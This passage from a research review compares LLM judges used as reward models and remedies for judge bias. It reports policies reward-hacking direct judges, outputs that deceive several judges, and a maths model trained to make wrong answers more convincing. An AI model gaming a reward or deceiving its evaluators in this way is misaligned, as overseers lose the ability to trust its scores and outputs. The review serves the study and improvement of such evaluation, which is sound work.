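Agreement on a fixed test set would not have predicted that the 14B direct judge would be the one whose policies collapsed. On 738 examples, it agreed with the strong judge slightly more than the 4B reasoning judge did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 87.82 against 85.94 (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

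### What the reasoning judges needed

Liu, Yu and colleagues then changed the judges' training to find out what made the difference.

| Judge | Agreement with the strong judge | Result of training policies on its scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B direct | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 14B direct, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| 4B reasoning, no distilled traces | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
| 8B reasoning, no distilled traces | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
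| 4B reasoning, distilled traces | 85.94 | Strong judge's score keeps rising |
| 8B reasoning, low effort (43 tokens) | 79.88 | More severe hacking than at medium effort |
| 8B reasoning, medium effort (200 tokens) | 85.99 | Better policies than at low effort, worse than at high |
| 8B reasoning, high effort (982 tokens) | 89.34 | Strong judge's score keeps rising |

Reasoning judges lost their advantage when they were trained without distilled traces. The two 4B judges differ by less than a point in agreement, yet training with one led to reward hacking and training with the other led to steadily rising scores. The advantage therefore depended on whose reasoning the judge had learned to imitate, not just on writing a trace before the verdict.

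Grading rubrics could not replace the traces. The strong judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14B direct judge used these rubrics both in its own training and when grading the policies. This raised its agreement above that of every reasoning judge in the table, but the policies still learned to exploit it.

Judges with higher reasoning effort led to better policies, unlike in most earlier tests of thinking budgets. Each judge had learned from traces written at its own effort level. The judges that reasoned for longer also agreed more with the strong judge, and the low-effort judge learned from fewer examples (about 125,000), so the improvement may not come from longer reasoning itself.

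The judge's size also mattered. Policies trained on scores from a 1.7B reasoning judge eventually got worse, though less severely than policies trained with a direct judge of the same size. Using Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without further training produced only limited improvement.

### Less biased, or fooled by the same things?

The policies had learned to produce outputs that deceived both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, the judge on the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, so their rising scores did not mean that the answers were good.

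The strong judge can expose a flaw in the training judge, such as a bias, only if it doesn't share that flaw. When a policy exploits a flaw that only the training judge has, the strong judge's score falls, but when both judges have the flaw, both scores rise. The direct judges, which had learned only from scores, evidently had flaws that the strong judge lacked. The reasoning judges had learned from the strong judge's reasoning traces and probably picked up its flaws along with its skill. Reasoning judges trained without those traces failed, which fits this explanation.

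On the creative-writing part of the benchmark, a policy trained from the 8B Llama model with the 4B reasoning judge scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1's 89.2%. Policies trained from the other two models did less well. Inheritance is unlikely to be the full explanation, because GPT-4.1 had no part in training the judges. Some blind spots may be common to many LLM judges.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4B Qwen3 model on school maths, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward, with no reference solutions. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while only about 20% were correct throughout. Judges not used in training also accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards, with the share rising from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. The model had to answer without reasoning, which kept its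 accuracy low and left many wrong answers that training could make more convincing. When it could reason before answering, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was much smaller.

What the judge reasons about also matters. When prompted to recompute the answer, Zhou's judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's, it accepted 1.2%. A policy trained with this kind of solve-first grading as the reward did not learn to fool the judge. Because Zhou checked the answers against known solutions, this is better evidence of a robust reward than a rising score from another LLM judge, but it applies only to questions with known solutions.

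The reasoning judges in the Meta and Yale experiment may still have been less biased than the direct ones. At least at 4B and above, they avoided the flaws that made policies collapse under the direct judges, and the rapid rise in the strong judge's score came late. A reasoning judge might therefore work well as the source of reward for a short training run. Knowing when to stop would require a check that catches what the judge misses. In this experiment, that check was the researchers' reading of more than 100 outputs.

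### The opposite result with a direct judge as the standard

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran a similar experiment on creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* and found that direct judges usually trained better policies. They judged quality with a 32B Qwen3 model, itself trained as a direct judge on pairs of Reddit stories in which the story with more votes counted as better. This model labelled the training pairs for smaller Qwen3 judges and later rated the policies' stories.

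Reasoning judges of every size were more accurate than direct judges on fixed story pairs. But in training, policies reached a higher peak rating with direct judges in seven of eight matched settings. The average difference in peak rating was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their rating after the peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained by direct judges.

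Further training could make a reasoning judge a worse source of reward. One judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

The two experiments agree more than their headline results suggest. The reasoning judges in the creative-writing study learned by reinforcement learning alone, without distilled traces, and judges trained that way also failed in the Meta and Yale experiment. The other main difference is the type of model that rated the policies. Reasoning judges did better when it was a reasoning model, and direct judges did better when it was a direct judge. Both results could partly reflect how closely each training judge resembled the model that rated the policies, a possibility Raychev and colleagues raise for their own result. They also had a different direct judge compare 80 pairs of stories. It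 preferred the story from the policy trained with the direct judge in 42 pairs, which is too close to half to confirm that policy's advantage.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a third comparison, which kept each judge's weights fixed and varied only whether it wrote a critique before its verdict, after it, or not at all. The judges graded medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. Writing the critique after the verdict produced the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 settings.

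This is weak evidence against reasoning first, because a critique written after the verdict cannot have influenced it. The fair test of reasoning compares the critique-first judge with the judge that wrote no critique. With the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, the version without a critique trained the better policy in four settings, the critique-first version did so in three, and they tied in one. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, is a reasoning model, so the position of its critique is a poorer guide to whether it reasoned first. The advantage of adding a critique afterwards may come from the wording of the prompt or from chance.

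### Effects on length and style

According to the report on *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a reasoning model, its developers tested their generative reward models for length bias and tried to reduce it before training, but the bias often still appeared during training. They therefore tracked whether the policy's answers grew longer without improving, and adjusted the reward model when they did. The choice of judge can also affect length bias. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a Claude Sonnet judge rewarded longer answers than the other judges did, and more of the policy's answers then reached the length limit.

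Direct judges don't prevent stylistic drift either. In one setting Raychev and colleagues examined, a policy trained with a direct judge opened 94% of its stories with the same line, yet the standard judge rated the policy highly.

Rewarding only correct verdicts can also make a reasoning judge's own reasons worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), such training raised the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other from 17.8% to 62.0%. More of the reasons also concerned only style. The researchers then trained a second judge that earned a high reward only if its verdict was right and its reasons matched those of human experts, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. On Arena-Hard-V2, the policy trained with this judge scored 69.1% in creative writing, compared with 62.0% for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge.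 On hard prompts, the gain was only about two points, within the margin of error.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training a judge on human critiques as well as verdicts. The policy trained with this judge had an average win rate of 52.3% across four LLM judges, compared with 39.4% for a policy whose judge was trained on verdicts alone. It also wrote shorter answers, so a preference for long answers is unlikely to explain its higher win rate. But these comparisons also used Arena-Hard-V2, and a policy can score high on that benchmark by deceiving the judge.

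## Which instructions and checks make a reasoning judge less biased?

Most of the reasoning judges described so far were given no instructions about what to consider. Telling a judge what to consider, or making it check its verdict afterwards, can reduce bias further. But most tests of these methods put the misleading cue only on wrong answers, so a judge can also score well by treating the cue as a sign of a bad answer.

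### Planning before judging

Huang and colleagues suspected that reasoning models chose BiasBench's long, detailed wrong answers because such answers earn credit on many criteria. In their remedy, PlanJudge, the judge first gets an evaluation plan that separates primary from secondary criteria. For reasoning tasks, for example, the researchers' own plan puts a correct solution above code style and length of explanation. The judge then follows the plan to compare the answers and give its verdict.

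The plan can be one the researchers wrote for that type of task, one the judge writes after reading the question, or a combination of the two. The table shows accuracy on BiasBench.

| Judge | No plan | Hand-written plan | Judge's own plan | Combined plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 65.00% | 75.00% | 81.25% | 97.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.25% | 92.11% | 81.25% | 98.75% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 67.50% | 82.50% | 83.75% | 95.00% |
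| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.50% | 87.50% | 75.00% | 93.59% |

With the combined plan, R1 got 78 of the 80 pairs right, up from 52. The plan also raised accuracy on LLMBar by 4 to 10 points, although all four judges did worse on one group of 47 pairs.

Plans that the judges wrote on their own helped much less. They raised R1 to the level V3 had reached without a plan, left V3's score unchanged, and lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by six pairs. So the benefit of a plan depends heavily on what it contains.

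The researchers may have fitted their plans to the test. The only hand-written plans the paper prints are those for RewardBench, with one for each category. The Chat plan describes the worse answer as "typically brief", which fits the wrong answers in that benchmark but would be bad advice on a test of length bias. The prompt for writing a plan also has a slot for the benchmark category. If the BiasBench plans contain similar descriptions, R1's jump to 97.50% mostly shows that it can follow hints about which answers are wrong.

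Other parts of the procedure could also explain some of the gain. The prompt for the second step tells the judge to ignore length and order, and a plan may include a worked answer, which would make this a form of solve-first grading. Worked answers could explain why R1 went from 7 to 11 correct out of 12 on the familiar-knowledge pairs, since a list of priorities alone would not supply the missing knowledge. A fairer test would apply the same plans to pairs in which the longer or more detailed answer is better.

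*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* had the judge write one rubric per question, without hand-written hints, and use it for every pair of answers to that question. This cut the rate of conflicting verdicts after the answers were swapped by 16.1% and contradictions in the overall ranking by 11.0%. The paper attributes this to judges changing their criteria from pair to pair when they have no fixed rubric. Raising a judge's reasoning effort brought only a minor improvement. These figures measure consistency, which a judge can achieve even with a bad rubric.

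### Naming the bias, checking for it, or showing examples

Wang and colleagues tried three simpler remedies in their 2025 study. The first was a prompt that named four biases and explained how to resist each, for example by forming a judgment before considering others' opinions. The second was a general instruction to check the reasoning for bias and correct it. The third was five worked examples in which the right answer differed from the one the cue favored. The table shows average accuracy for the five models in the bandwagon test.

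| Condition | Truthy-DPO (preferences) | Chemistry (facts) |
|---|---|---|
| No claimed majority | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Claimed majority, no remedy | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Prompt naming the biases | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| General self-check | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Worked examples | 0.74 | 0.54 |

All three remedies helped on the preference pairs. But the worked examples raised accuracy to 10 points above its level with no majority cue, whereas a judge that simply ignored the majority would only return to that level. The claimed majority always backed the worse of the two answers, so the examples may have taught the judge to pick the other one, which was always correct.

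The chemistry results provide little evidence about bias, because the claimed majority hadn't lowered average accuracy to begin with. The prompt naming the biases lowered Llama 3.3's accuracy by 12 points, and the worked examples lowered GPT-4o's by 13. The examples raised average accuracy only because Llama 3.3 jumped from 0.43 to 0.81, while the other four models lost an average of 5 points. Rejecting the majority's choice rules out only one option in ten, so it can't explain that jump.

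The paper recommends the self-check especially for reasoning models. But in the bandwagon tests, the self-check raised accuracy by an average of 10 points for the two reasoning models and 8 for the other three, a difference too small to support recommending it especially for reasoning models.

None of the three remedies clearly reduced position bias. On Truthy-DPO, average accuracy without a remedy was 4 points higher when the better answer came second. The gap was 6 points when the biases were named, 9 with the self-check and 4 with the examples. This fits the earlier suggestion that a judge can discount a suspicious sentence more easily than an order that looks normal.

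### Checking the verdict afterwards

A separate model can also do the checking. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, built a reasoning-based bias detector that reads a judge's verdict, writes an analysis and labels the verdict biased or unbiased. If the label is "biased", the judge receives the analysis and judges again. This repeats until the detector finds no bias, up to a set number of rounds.

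To train the detector, the researchers collected verdicts on questions in a plain version and a version with a cue. A verdict counted as biased if the judge was right on the plain version and wrong on the version with the cue. A stronger reasoning model then analysed each verdict, and the researchers kept only the analyses that reached the correct conclusion about bias. About 1,670 of these were enough to train detectors with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

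Across eight judges, the 8-billion-parameter detector raised accuracy by an average of 18.5 points and consistency, which requires the judge to be right both times, by 10.9. Much of the accuracy gain came from length bias, which averaged a 37.2-point gain, compared with 9.9 for claimed majorities and 8.5 for emotional tone. The length test was extreme because the right answer was a bare number and the wrong one included about a paragraph of working. On pairs from LLMBar and JudgeBench, the same detector gained only 1 to 2 points on average, although the 14-billion-parameter version gained 5 to 11.

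One experiment tests whether the content of the reasoning matters by having GPT-4o reconsider its verdicts after receiving either the detector's yes-or-no label alone or the full analysis.

| Bias | No detector | Label only | Full analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 71.6% | 76.4% | 91.2% |
| Claimed majority | 51.8% | 53.6% | 59.0% |
| Emotional tone | 82.4% | 83.2% | 85.2% |
| Position (consistency) | 54.4% | 56.6% | 61.0% |

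The analysis helped more than the label in every row. But the analysis also compares the answers, so it may help by showing which one is right. The researchers count a verdict as biased only if it is wrong, so the detector has to be a fairly good judge itself to spot bias reliably.

Newer judges may not need a separate detector. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter detector against two simpler remedies. In one, the prompt named and described the bias before the judge decided. In the other, the judge critiqued its own verdict for that bias and then decided again, a step similar to asking people to consider the opposite. The judges kept their default reasoning, and the standard prompt already told them to avoid bias. Each cell gives percentages for Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, in that order.

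| Bias | Standard prompt | Bias named | Self-critique | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 79, 71, 51 | 91, 83, 75 | 84, 82, 66 | 81, 78, 62 |
| Length | 94, 95, 76 | 95, 94, 75 | 99, 96, 92 | 98, 97, 89 |
| Formatting | 98, 95, 91 | 97, 95, 91 | 98, 97, 96 | 95, 94, 89 |
| Position (consistency) | 87, 80, 84 | 86, 84, 86 | 92, 78, 88 | 82, 76, 60 |

Self-critique helped in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The detector made all three judges less consistent when the order of the answers was swapped. It also lowered accuracy in five of nine cases involving biases it wasn't trained on.

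Naming the bias worked best against fake citations. Claude got 106 of the authority pairs wrong with the standard prompt. Naming the bias corrected 62 of them, and self-critique corrected 28. A judge can often find a plausible reason for an answer it has already chosen. In one case, Claude recognised during self-critique that a cited paper was fraudulent but still approved its verdict, because the answer citing the paper seemed more relevant to the question.

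A critique also works better when the prompt names the bias to look for. Naming the right bias raised Claude's scores by an average of 3.1 points over the seven biases, compared with 1.8 when the prompt asked it to check for "any systematic bias".

These results have two weaknesses. In the authority, confidence and formatting tests, the wrong answer always carried the cue, so a judge could have done well just by marking down answers with citations or confident wording. And Yin and colleagues didn't test a second pass without a critique, so some of the benefit may come from judging again.

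### What swapping the order can remove

The usual remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and average the results. This cancels a preference for one position, but it can't remove a preference for length, formatting or fake citations, because those features stay with the answer when the order changes.

Judges differ in which position they favour. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) found in *The Format is the Filter* that, on the same pairs, DeepSeek and Qwen judges leaned towards the second answer, while a Nemotron judge leaned strongly towards the first. A prompt that warns every judge against favouring the first answer, like the one Yin and colleagues use, could therefore increase the bias of some judges that already favour the second.

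Averaging the judge's probabilities across both answer orders is also less useful if the judge is nearly certain each time, as GPT-4o usually was with a chain of thought. If it gives an answer a 99% chance of being better in one order and a 1% chance in the other, the average is 50%, so the two runs show only that the judge can't be trusted on this pair.

Many pipelines record a tie when the judge's verdicts in the two orders conflict, which can make the results worse. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that when one answer is better, a judge that flips is still right in one of the two orders. Using a single random order gets half of these pairs right on average, but recording them as ties gets none right. If the judge never declares a tie itself, recording ties therefore lowers accuracy by half the flip rate on a benchmark where one answer is always better. It can help on a benchmark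 where human graders also declared ties.

### Nine strategies compared

The 2026 paper *Judging the Judges* found this pattern when it compared nine strategies, including a baseline, across five judges. The table shows agreement with the benchmark labels for four of them. The "all three" column combines swapping, a chain of thought and a five-part rubric. In each cell, the first figure is for MT-Bench, whose human labels include ties, and the second is for LLMBar, which has no ties.

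| Judge | Baseline | Swap | Chain of thought | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0%, 74.0% | 58.8%, 70.0% | 65.2%, 87.0% | 69.5%, 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0%, 73.4% | 66.5%, 62.3% | 65.4%, 76.4% | 65.7%, 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0%, 66.5% | 68.0%, 60.0% | 66.0%, 70.5% | 69.5%, 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0%, 83.5% | 66.7%, 76.0% | 66.2%, 83.5% | 65.5%, 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5%, 80.0% | 68.2%, 78.5% | 65.5%, 83.0% | 71.0%, 81.0% |

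Swapping the order of the answers helped every judge at least slightly on MT-Bench and hurt every judge on LLMBar. The losses for GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Llama are too large to be due to chance. If GPT-4o declared no ties itself, its 11-point loss would mean it reversed its verdict on about 22% of the LLMBar pairs when the answers were swapped.

Chain of thought was the best single strategy on LLMBar for three of the judges, but only Claude's gain was statistically significant. The baseline prompt also asked for brief reasoning, so the comparison with step-by-step reasoning did not test judges without reasoning.

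Reasoning and swapping the order of the answers can work well together. On MT-Bench, swapping alone turned 32.8% of Claude's verdicts into ties, but adding step-by-step reasoning and a rubric cut this to 12.5%, because Claude gave the same verdict in both orders more often.

The largest bias in the study was a preference for markdown formatting over plain prose with the same content. On a scale from −1 to 1, it was 0.76 for Gemini Pro and 0.68 for Claude. Chain of thought lowered these figures to 0.60 and 0.49. Swapping the order of the answers hardly changed them, as expected, because the formatting moves with the answer. Two human annotators preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while four of the five judges preferred it at least 73% of the time.

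### Which checks suit which task

For questions with one clearly better answer, the evidence favours step-by-step reasoning, with a verified reference answer where one exists. Running both orders is still useful for finding unreliable verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that even its strongest judges changed 12% to 15% of their verdicts on LLMBar after a swap. But the conflicting pairs should go to a person or a better judge rather than count as ties. Having copies of one model debate them is a poor substitute, since this usually made verdicts less consistent in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*

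For ranking models on open-ended questions, where real ties are common, the best-supported method is to judge each pair of answers in both orders, using step-by-step reasoning and the same rubric for every answer to a question. Converting all the answers to plain text first removes the formatting cue, which no prompt in these studies eliminated. If judging both orders costs too much, randomising the order at least stops position bias from consistently favouring one model.

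When developers know which cue is likely to bias the judge, they can easily name it in the prompt. This works well against fake citations, but self-critique works better against length bias. If the prompt claims that most people prefer one answer, deleting the claim is easier than getting the judge to ignore it. Before relying on any of these instructions, developers should also test them with the cue attached to the better answer, to make sure the judge hasn't just learned to penalise the cue.

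The case for these remedies is weaker when the judge supplies the reward in training, because no study of them trained a policy against the corrected judge. A policy could learn to write answers that satisfy the plan or pass the critique, just as policies have learned to exploit judges with rubrics.
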